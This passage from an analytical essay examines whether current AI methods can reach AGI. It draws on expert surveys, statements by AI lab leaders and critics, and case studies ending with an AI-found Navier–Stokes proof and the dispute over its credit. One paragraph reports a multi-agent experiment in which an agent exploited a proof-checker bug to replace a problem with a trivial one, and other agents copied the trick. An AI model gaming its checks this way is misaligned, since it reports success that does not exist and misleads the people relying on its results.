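About half of the respondents went further and said that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure (50%) or strong assumptions designed in by experts (51%). Language models have since become far more capable without such explicit representations. But developers also changed how they trained the models, so this progress doesn't show that scaling alone would have been enough.

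### Employer, field and date

Most respondents to the AAAI and NLP surveys were academics, who may have reasons to be sceptical of scaling. Their careers depend on publishing new ideas, and few can afford to train the largest models. Staff at AI companies, by contrast, have an incentive to favour scaling. In the NLP survey, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Respondents who thought so also tended to think the field focused too much on scale.

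Still, the evidence that where respondents work changes their answers is fairly weak. In the NLP survey, none of the ten strongest correlations between respondents' backgrounds and their opinions involved the question about scaling. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found almost no difference between groups of experts across surveys that included the question about cognitive limitations. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. But all this evidence comes from samples with few employees of the leading laboratories.

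A researcher's field and circle can matter more on particular questions. In the 2012–2013 poll, 46% of respondents from a conference on AGI thought that whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, might be among the most useful approaches, compared with none from a list of the most-cited AI authors. Cremer found that pessimists about deep learning often drew on what they knew of animal intelligence. Location may matter too, as 61% of Americans but only 31% of Europeans in the NLP survey thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. People who thought so were more likely to believe in scaling.

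The meaning of "current approaches" and "existing techniques" depends on when a survey is run. In 2022 few language researchers would have included reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which is now standard. As the field adopts new methods, more people could say that existing techniques are enough even if nobody has changed their mind about what AGI requires. To measure changes of opinion, organisers would have to ask about the same list of techniques each time.

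### A better question

A better survey could ask how likely developers are to build AGI by 2050 if they can scale, refine and combine every technique in use today, but nobody discovers another method as new as the transformer was. The organisers would also need to define AGI and specify whether borderline cases, such as the first reasoning models, count as new methods.

Respondents should also give the probability of AGI by 2050 without the restriction to known methods. Someone who answers 50% without the restriction and 45% with it thinks new ideas would make little difference, while someone who answers 50% and 5% thinks AGI by that date depends on them. If organisers had only the 5%, they could not tell whether the respondent thinks AGI needs new ideas or thinks it is a long way off whatever methods researchers discover.

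Asking about the restricted case also separates what AGI requires from how it will arrive. Researchers will keep looking for new methods, and a breakthrough might produce the first AGI even if known techniques would have produced it a few years later. A researcher who expects this would say in a simpler survey that AGI will come from a breakthrough, and readers would wrongly conclude that she thinks one is necessary.

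## Arguments of laboratory heads and prominent scientists

In public statements, individual researchers give reasons that survey answers leave out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the leaders of OpenAI believe that developing current methods further will produce AGI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects that AGI will also require one or two major innovations. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, who all helped create modern machine learning, think that further development of current methods will not be enough.

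### Amodei's extrapolation

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues mainly from the rate of improvement. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI models, which could hardly program at all four years earlier, now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies and had made similar gains in biology and physics. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, he thinks AI is only a few years from "a country of geniuses in a data center". As an argument that known methods are enough for AGI, this needs three premises:

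1. AI's abilities have improved quickly for years in many fields.
2. Whatever caused the improvement will continue, without any new idea.
3. The improving abilities include everything AGI requires.

The evidence supports the first premise well for programming, but less well for messier work. Naam found that the length of tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied.

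The second premise is harder to defend, because new methods already contributed to the trend. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a short collection of researchers' opinions, notes that reasoning models and tool use both arrived after GPT-4, and implies that the field would be less advanced if everyone had decided three years earlier that it needed nothing else. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades because engineers kept inventing ways to make transistors smaller. Someone who extrapolated that growth in 1980 would have been right about the chips of 2000, but wrong to conclude that the factories of 1980 could make them. Similarly, an extrapolation can correctly predict when AGI will arrive without showing that today's methods will produce it.

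The third premise fails if some necessary ability isn't improving at all. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory, which makes up a tenth of the total score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A straight line through the two models' total scores reaches 100% in early 2029, but a system that improved only in the other areas could score at most 90%.

Amodei once said that if you "eyeball" the rate of improvement, it makes you think AI will get there by 2026 or 2027. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and called on the industry to slow down. This was a new policy position, but his technical argument had not changed.

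### OpenAI's claim to know the way

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his essay *Reflections* that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". He did not describe the method. *'It's missing something'* (2025) reports that in August he called GPT-5 a significant step towards AGI but said it was missing "many things quite important", such as the ability to keep learning after its launch. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI already knew how to add the missing abilities, but he didn't say it did.

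Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a fuller argument in April 2026 in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI had just abandoned its video generator to concentrate on its GPT models. Brockman said that one underlying technology now handles text, speech, images and code, so the company doesn't need a separate invention for each. He argued that every stage of building a model can still improve, and that the gains multiply because a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes when it starts learning by trial and error, and the software around it then gives it context and tools. He concluded that text models are "going to go to AGI".

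This is closer to the integration view than to a belief in pure scaling. Brockman said that progress is "no longer just about the model" and now depends on the harness as well. He also expected OpenAI to do further scientific research along the way. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes".

Brockman estimated that OpenAI was 70–80% of the way to AGI. His personal definition of AGI was AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer but may still have odd weaknesses, and he admitted that where to draw the line was more a "vibe" than science. The estimate is also a poor guide to how long the rest will take, because the remaining work could be harder.

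In August OpenAI's leaders set out their plans in interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, Altman believed the coming Astra model's ability to generate new knowledge could bring the company closer to AGI, which implies he thought it had not yet reached AGI. On 3 September Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Brockman's estimate had therefore risen from 70–80% to 100% in about five months, with no agreed measure for others to check it against.

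Brockman conceded that OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks it could measure, starting with mathematics and programming, but had been less able to teach them things like writing a good poem. He expects to close this gap by having AI systems grade such work against written criteria. This extends a known method, but it can improve a model's poems only as far as the grader can tell better ones from worse.

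A laboratory may also know how to build a system without knowing how to build it safely. In September OpenAI wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the company admitted it did not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

### Hassabis and one or two more ideas

Hassabis describes his laboratory's effort as half scaling and half innovation, and he bets that AGI will need both. He has said that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post, highlights continual learning and world models from his list of missing abilities. World models are internal models of how an environment behaves that let a system work out the consequences of an action before taking it.

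He reasons that language models will be part of the answer because they keep getting better, but may not be all of it because they still lack certain abilities and are surprisingly weak in places. In an interview published by CMSWire, he rejected LeCun's view that language models are a dead end. He thinks the only debate is whether they are "a key component or the only component" of AGI.

That leaves open the possibility that no other component is needed. Dividing the effort in half is sensible even for someone who is unsure, because even a 30% chance of needing a new idea would be a good reason to look for one. The split is therefore weaker evidence of what Hassabis expects than his stated bet.

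In May 2026, Hassabis told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). Axios attributes this change to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. Hassabis also said he had chosen some of his recent language, such as "foothills of the singularity", to make governments and economists take AI more seriously.

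Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed version of the middle position in *From AGI to ASI*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg. They see a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe of pretraining, further training, step-by-step reasoning, retrieval and tools is not enough for AGI, which fits the doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey. They divide the missing work into "evolutions" of the current approach, some of which they consider necessary, and "paradigm shifts", such as completely new architectures, which may not be needed.

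They count continual learning, much longer working memory and more reliable decisions as evolutions because many researchers with access to the largest models are already working on these problems. This shows that the problems are popular, but not that known methods will solve them. Many physicists have worked on nuclear fusion for decades, but we can't infer from this how many new ideas a commercial reactor needs.

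Genewein and colleagues also name faults that come from learning from text collected in advance and so might eventually require a bigger change. For example, a record of what an expert did usually omits some of what the expert knew, so a model that learns to copy the expert may act as if it had information it doesn't have. All of these faults are somewhat less severe in newer models, but nobody knows whether that improvement will continue.

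The paper's case for optimism is theoretical. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent. It predicts its surroundings by weighing every explanation a computer could express, giving more weight to simpler ones, and then chooses the actions with the best expected results. No computer can run AIXI, but pretraining on an enormous range of text produces an approximate general predictor, and reinforcement learning or a scaffold can add planning. On this view, developers already have roughly the right parts. Genewein and colleagues call the argument incomplete and inconclusive. Its main weakness is that we can't infer how well a practical approximation will perform from an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

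### The case against language models as a foundation

LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, has two main arguments. The first is that text contains too little about the world to produce human-level intelligence. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total, which is comparable to all the text a large language model learns from. But bytes are a poor measure of useful information, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and people who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else. The argument is more convincing for robots than for definitions of AGI that cover only non-physical work.

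LeCun also argues that a model that writes one word at a time will drift away from the right answer. If each word has an independent chance *e* of being a fatal mistake, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. Reasoning models have largely refuted this argument, because its assumption that mistakes are independent and fatal is wrong. These models write many thousands of words before answering and do better as a result, because they can notice a mistake and go back.

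Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people say rather than to achieve anything in the world. A system without a goal can't tell whether an action turned out well, so it can't learn from experience. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards partly answers this objection, since it gives a model a goal and adjusts its weights according to the result. However, that learning stops when the company releases the model, and Sutton argues that an intelligent agent should keep learning throughout its life.

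Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist before he founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI had gone through an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He doubted that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed". His main premise is that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but is less useful in a job than a talented student who practises for 100 hours.

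The results of 2026 count less against this criticism than against LeCun's argument about accumulating mistakes. A model that solves a famous mathematics problem after practising on enormous numbers of mathematics problems is consistent with Sutskever's comparison. The comparison would be wrong if a model became good at an unfamiliar job after about as much practice as a person needs.

Other critics suggested different changes at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026). The computer scientist Yejin Choi called for "an entirely different learning paradigm", in which AI learns from much less data by thinking harder about it. Eric Xing wanted new architectures that combine symbols with continuous signals. Yoshua Bengio proposed a new training objective that would make a model's predictions honest, but said that the architecture could stay the same.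 His aim is safety, so his proposal is not evidence that AI needs a new method to become more capable.

These critics agree that something is missing but disagree about what. LeCun wants systems to learn world models from video, Sutton wants agents to learn continually from rewards, and Sutskever wants better generalisation.

### Minsky, Goertzel and the bitter lesson

The idea that intelligence comes from combining many parts is much older than language models. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of which is intelligent on its own. He wrote that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". On that view, searching for one decisive breakthrough is a mistake.

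Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed framework that combines memory, reasoning and learning. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began it in the early 1980s. Soar holds the current situation in a working memory and applies rules to it. If the rules don't settle what to do next, it treats the difficulty as a smaller problem, solves it and stores the solution as a new rule. Soar kept learning from experience decades ago, though only in the form of explicit rules. This complicates the claim that continual learning needs a fundamental breakthrough. The field has long had the concept but lacks a version that works in a neural network with billions of weights.

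Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, designed OpenCog around what he calls cognitive synergy. Several methods, including probabilistic logic and a program that evolves other programs, work on a shared store of knowledge, and when one gets stuck, another is supposed to help. For example, a logical reasoner with too many possible next steps could choose among them using patterns found by another component.

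None of these systems has come close to the range of a modern language model, and Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* suggests why. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but those programs were eventually overtaken by search and learning, general methods that can take advantage of more computing power. By this reasoning, engineers who decide how the parts of a mind should fit together are making the same mistake of building in their own understanding.

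*Grounded Scaling* (2026) summarises Sutton's bitter lesson as a claim about algorithms, that general methods which exploit computing power beat clever human designs. People often cite the lesson as proof that AI needs only more computing power, but somebody still has to discover those methods. Genewein and colleagues point out that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic field, including chess. The large gains came from making the search more efficient, for instance by learning to estimate which positions are promising. Sutton believes both in the bitter lesson and in the need for something other than language models.

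The lesson does count against part of the integration view. Developers who write detailed instructions for how an agent should plan, divide up and check its work build in their own ideas about thinking, and a better-trained model may make those instructions unnecessary. The lesson counts less against tools such as search engines and proof checkers, which provide facts or exact calculations rather than instructions on how to think.

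Teams of AI agents differ from the simple, specialised processes Minsky described, although they look like a revival of his idea. According to Genewein and colleagues, the specialisation in today's teams is often superficial, because each member is a general model with different instructions, and much of the benefit comes from doing many things at once. The success of such teams is evidence that combining existing systems can be powerful, but not that intelligence can arise from parts that have none, as Minsky's theory holds.

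### Whether AI can supply the missing ideas

Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems well short of AGI could speed up the search for new methods. If they can, any need for a breakthrough would delay AGI less than the history of the field suggests.

The argument relies partly on how quickly companies can add AI systems that do research. Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people took decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many of these AI systems within hours by diverting computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware.

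Companies already use AI heavily in research. Fortune reports that by mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. Hassabis told Axios in May that such use was only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive but the systems don't yet improve on their own.

How much time this saves depends on which parts of the search AI can speed up. Suppose finding a missing idea would take ten years at the old pace. If AI immediately doubles the pace, the search takes five years. If the pace starts at the old rate and doubles every year, the search takes about three. But if three of the original ten years are spent on steps that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for long experiments, the search will take at least three years however fast everything else becomes.

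Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and argue that most tests of AI's research ability use the first type. In their own project, agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. A plausible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that are easy to check.

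Todd (2026) replies in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that critics confuse being worse at something with failing to improve at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and is improving at almost all of them. He also argues that finding a better learning algorithm is probably itself a checkable task, and that one could be found in as little as a year.

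Todd's second point is strong for some missing ideas and weak for others. An agent looking for an algorithm that reaches the same test score with half the computing power can try thousands of candidates and measure each one. Continual learning is harder to test, because the measure is whether a system gets better at a job over several months. A company could build shorter simulated jobs, but it would have to judge whether success in them carried over to real jobs. New concepts often come from the earlier decision about which problem to work on, and nobody can check that decision automatically.

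Automatic checks can also fail when many agents work hard to pass them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents then reported this and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. An automated search for new learning algorithms could similarly report improvements that don't exist.

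A deeper objection is that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to invent new ones. Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, calls this the "abstraction barrier". Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on science written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would develop general relativity, because it wouldn't have calculus or the concept of universal gravitation.

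The comparison is somewhat unfair, since no individual scientist of that time could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of experiments and intermediate theories, so the model should get an equivalent opportunity. However, AI's best-known discoveries so far do not clearly go beyond combining existing concepts. For example, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture by applying a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, which was an impressive new combination.

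If the missing pieces of AGI are also combinations of that kind, AI is well suited to finding them, but then AGI doesn't need a fundamental breakthrough. The argument is weaker if AGI needs a fundamentally new concept, because there is much less evidence that AI can provide one. Even then, AI can help by writing code and running experiments for human researchers, which would shorten the delay without removing it.

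Narayanan (2026) takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no single achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This could be true even if AI does find the missing ideas, because the claim is about how quickly society changes rather than what AI can do.

### Incentives and inside knowledge

Almost everyone in this debate recommends the approach they already work on. OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous investment to scale up current methods, and investors are more likely to provide it if they believe those methods lead to AGI. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market worth $30 trillion.

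The sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company exists to develop an alternative to language models. Sutskever's company can't match the computing budgets of its largest rivals, so an age of research would suit it. Choi works on methods that let models learn while in use, and Xing builds new architectures. Hassabis's half-and-half approach suits a laboratory that invented the transformer, and he cites its "deep and rich research bench" as an advantage. Kapoor and colleagues published their essay to announce a new research organisation that studies what limits AI's effects. AGI's status as a goal is also disputed, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites several critics who question the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI.

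These interests don't show that anyone is insincere. LeCun criticised language models for years while working for a company that was spending heavily on them, then left to pursue his own approach. His belief clearly came before his financial interest. Many people at Anthropic and OpenAI probably also joined because they already believed in scaling.

Statements that go against a speaker's interests are more informative. Altman listed what GPT-5 lacked at its launch, when he had good reason to praise it, and Brockman admitted that OpenAI's bet on text models might miss something. Amodei's call for a slowdown is a less clear example. Slower progress could cost Anthropic revenue, but Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and the leader has the least to lose if everyone slows down. In November Amodei followed the call with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which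 proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Those steps are more persuasive than the call because they bind Anthropic but not its competitors.

Laboratory heads also know things that outsiders don't. In April 2026 Brockman said OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models" that year, and five months later an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. His access to unfinished systems seems to have helped him predict the progress of the following months.

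That advantage is smaller for questions further removed from the systems already in development. A company can know that its next model is better without knowing whether the last obstacle to AGI will require a new idea. People with similar access have reached different conclusions. Sutskever helped to lead OpenAI's research until 2024 and now doubts that scale will be enough, while Altman and Brockman, who worked with him, are confident. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI with them, has said only that "it's hard to know what we need".

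## What recent advances were made of

Arguments about what AGI still needs often rest on a view of how AI advanced in the past. People who think developers built earlier advances from known techniques will more readily believe that AGI can be built the same way. Readers can partly check such views against the published record, which shows what parts of an advance already existed, what its developers added, and often whether specialists had said beforehand what was missing.

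### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Programmers had known for decades that Go was hard because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, too many to search far ahead, and because nobody could write a formula for judging who was winning an unfinished game. From 2006 the best programs worked around these problems with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick, partly random games from a position, counts the wins, and spends more effort on the moves that have done well.

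Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) added neural networks to this search in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games until it correctly predicted the player's next move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. They also trained a value network on positions from 30 million self-play games to estimate the chance of winning from any position. During a match, the policy network picked out promising moves to search, and the value network helped evaluate the resulting positions.

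The main parts of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, already existed. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned by playing against itself in the 1950s, the type of neural network AlphaGo used to process the board dates from the 1980s, and two research groups had trained such networks to predict human Go moves in 2014. Programmers knew they lacked a good way to evaluate Go positions. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski had trained a neural network to do this in the early 1990s, but the result was nowhere near professional strength. DeepMind had much more computing power. The version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional player ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips.

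AlphaGo therefore combined existing methods, and it still surprised specialists. Rémi Coulom, a pioneer of Monte Carlo tree search, told Wired in 2014 that computers might need another ten years to beat the best Go players.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models combine writing out intermediate steps with reinforcement learning, and both techniques had been published by early 2022. In late 2021, Nye and colleagues showed that language models calculate better if they write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad". Wei and colleagues soon got a similar effect just by putting worked examples in the prompt. Reinforcement learning is decades older, and OpenAI was already using it to train language models on human ratings of their answers.

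In March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues combined the two in *STaR*. Their model wrote out its reasoning for a set of problems, a program kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and the model was trained on that reasoning before trying again. This was a simple form of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and it came two and a half years before o1.

OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a comparable method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For one version, DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. The model's average score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it learned to write longer reasoning without human examples. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's and a separate model that graded each step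 of the reasoning, but abandoned both. What researchers learned was mostly that the simple method works very well if the pretrained model is good enough and is trained for long enough.

Specialists had identified the gap. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, argued in 2019 that deep learning needed to acquire slow, deliberate reasoning. They were less successful at saying what would fill it. Most of the AAAI respondents who answered questions about reasoning expected a system with human-level reasoning to be at least half symbolic, and reasoning models have come a long way with no symbolic half. (They may not have reached human-level reasoning in every field, so those respondents could still be right.)

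The combination also sped up progress across the field. Wiblin points out that since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen two to three times as fast as it did in the two years before.

### Coding agents and small gains in reliability

The coding agents that impressed programmers in December 2025 contained even less that was new. *ReAct* (2022) had already described the basic loop, in which a language model reasons, takes an action such as a search, reads the result and reasons again. Most of those programmers were using Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic had released in February 2025. Nine months later, Anthropic put a better model, Opus 4.5, into it.

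Wiblin attributes the improvement to more training, which the companies were focusing on coding. If he is right, the advance came from scaling and refinement, and the integration had happened earlier. Anthropic hasn't published its full training method, so the method could include a technique outsiders don't know about.

In the earlier example of a 100-step project, a small gain in reliability had a large effect because errors compound. More generally, if a project has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the project, the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*.

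| Success per step | 100-step projects completed | 1,000-step projects completed | Project length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | almost none | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

Each time an agent's error rate per step halves, the length of project it can complete roughly doubles. An improvement from 98% to 99% accuracy per step would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but someone giving it whole projects would notice the difference immediately.

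Delegation also has a threshold, because it saves time only if the agent succeeds often enough. Suppose a project would take a programmer four hours, describing it to an agent and checking the result takes her two, and she does the work herself whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 37% of the time, delegating takes an average of 2 + 0.63 × 4, or about 4.5 hours, which is longer than doing the project herself. At a 90% success rate, the average falls to 2.4 hours, so she should delegate.

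An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes 37% of 100-step projects. If it also catches and fixes four out of five of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.8%, and it completes 82% of them. Training a model to check its own work can therefore help as much as training it to avoid errors.

The formula is too optimistic in treating every failure as bad luck, as if another attempt would have the same chance of success as the first. METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, which suggests that the model lacked something those tasks required. Similarly, if an agent can't learn a job over several months, making fewer mistakes per step won't fix that.

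### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Under the official statement, a solver can either prove that flows stay smooth when no external force acts on the fluid (options A and B) or give an example of a breakdown, which may include a smooth external force (options C and D).

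Any flow satisfies the equations if the force is defined as whatever is left over. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that the difficulty is finding a flow that becomes infinitely fast while the leftover force stays smooth. In OpenAI's solution, which establishes C and D, a central vortex narrows as the singularity approaches. When the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the vortex's radius shrinks tenfold and the speeds in it grow slightly more than tenfold. Its energy still falls almost tenfold, because its volume shrinks so fast.

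The vortex has to join calmer fluid further out, and in the ring between them the leftover force would become infinite. The proof cancels the infinite part with small oscillating pulses:

1. A minute external force starts each pulse.
2. Neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds, and this difference amplifies the pulse.
3. The velocities in a pulse average out to zero around the ring, but the momentum they carry does not.
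4. Two families of pulses, in the right proportions, move enough momentum to cancel the infinite part of the force. Further corrections remove the remaining errors.

OpenAI's paper cites precedents for most of these ingredients. Methods for following small waves along a moving fluid date from the early 1990s, and Billant and Gallaire published a general criterion for instability in swirling flows in 2005. The use of oscillations to produce a required stress comes from convex integration, a technique that mathematicians had applied to fluids for more than a decade. *Cascade mechanisms for Navier-Stokes blow-up* (2026) describes OpenAI's flow as a combination of two simple models from the early 1970s of how energy passes from large eddies to smaller ones. The comparison is loose, since those models leave out the spatial structure of the fluid.

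The proof also contains new ideas. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University, rewrote it for human readers in two papers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) covers the vortex, and *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) covers the pulses. In Part I, they call OpenAI's work a major advance. In late November they published a shorter proof with a different construction, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026). There they credit OpenAI with two ideas they kept: a way to adjust one part of the vortex without disturbing the rest, and conditions under which two families of pulses can supply the required stress. Both are inventions, though they solve technical problems within this construction.

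Specialists knew fairly precisely what was missing. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building singularities using an external force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, by 2023 they had built one for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They built their solution from infinitely many layers. The force in each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, and the remaining step was to make it smooth.

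Many mathematicians expected the Navier–Stokes problem to be solved soon. Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). On 3 September the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called a mainly AI-generated solution "increasingly realistic". Four days later Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, Tao (2026) judged that their method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced its proof the next day.

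Few of them would have chosen OpenAI's route. In June, Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* reported a proof that when friction is added to the Euler equations, almost no singularity with symmetry about an axis survives. Vlad Vicol, who co-wrote the proof, said that success with that symmetry "would really require a miracle", but he was discussing fluids with no external force. The main flow of OpenAI's vortex has this symmetry, and the vortex works only because of its force. Later in September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that a vortex core like OpenAI's cannot become singular if the force is analytic. This condition is stricter than smoothness, and a force of zero meets it. Howlett concludes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes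 problem?* that the method can't settle the version without a force, which most specialists care about more.

### The dispute over where the method came from

On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine reported that both OpenAI and the Buckmaster–Alpöge team had relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The historical section of OpenAI's paper mentions neither of them.

The two approaches are similar in that both use an external force and add finer and finer waves, which the larger flow amplifies. But Tao (2026) explains that in the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa approach, the waves barely affect the larger flow. In OpenAI's proof, the waves' effect on the larger flow cancels the infinite force. This part is closer to convex integration, which Buckmaster and Vicol had applied to the Navier–Stokes equations in work that OpenAI does cite. Quanta's early judgement may therefore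 have been right about the general strategy but too strong about the details.

Buckmaster told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more about his work with Alpöge than it admitted, and that the knowledge might have reached its AI agents rather than its staff. He and Alpöge had used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's, and had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. Buckmaster also says OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge.

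OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) acknowledges that the company started on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It denies that OpenAI's researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, a denial Scientific American also reported. But the company could not rule out the unlikely possibility that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Live Science, OpenAI says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Buckmaster describes most of the previous year's progress as slow, so if OpenAI is right about those two months, the model can't have learned the decisive steps from him. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim, and *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026)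 notes that no evidence proves that the pair's private work trained the model.

The choice of an external force is less suspicious than it first seems. Martínez-Zoroa says most other groups were working on the problem without one, but OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all the official versions of the problem, so some of them would have tried a force anyway. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's own result on the Euler equations needs no force, unlike the one Buckmaster and Alpöge announced in September.

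The rumour was probably useful even if it contained no mathematics, since it suggested that AI could solve such problems. OpenAI's staff also directed the search. After nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used an AI tool to pass the best findings between groups. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and checking it in the proof language Lean took another 17. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and NPR estimated $6–10 million from the company's public prices.

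The dispute matters more for credit than for what the proof was made of, because the general strategy of using a force was already public, however the agents came across it. The dispute would matter more when using the proof to judge how inventive AI is, since any unpublished human work that reached the model would reduce the AI's share of the invention.

### The proofs of November 2026

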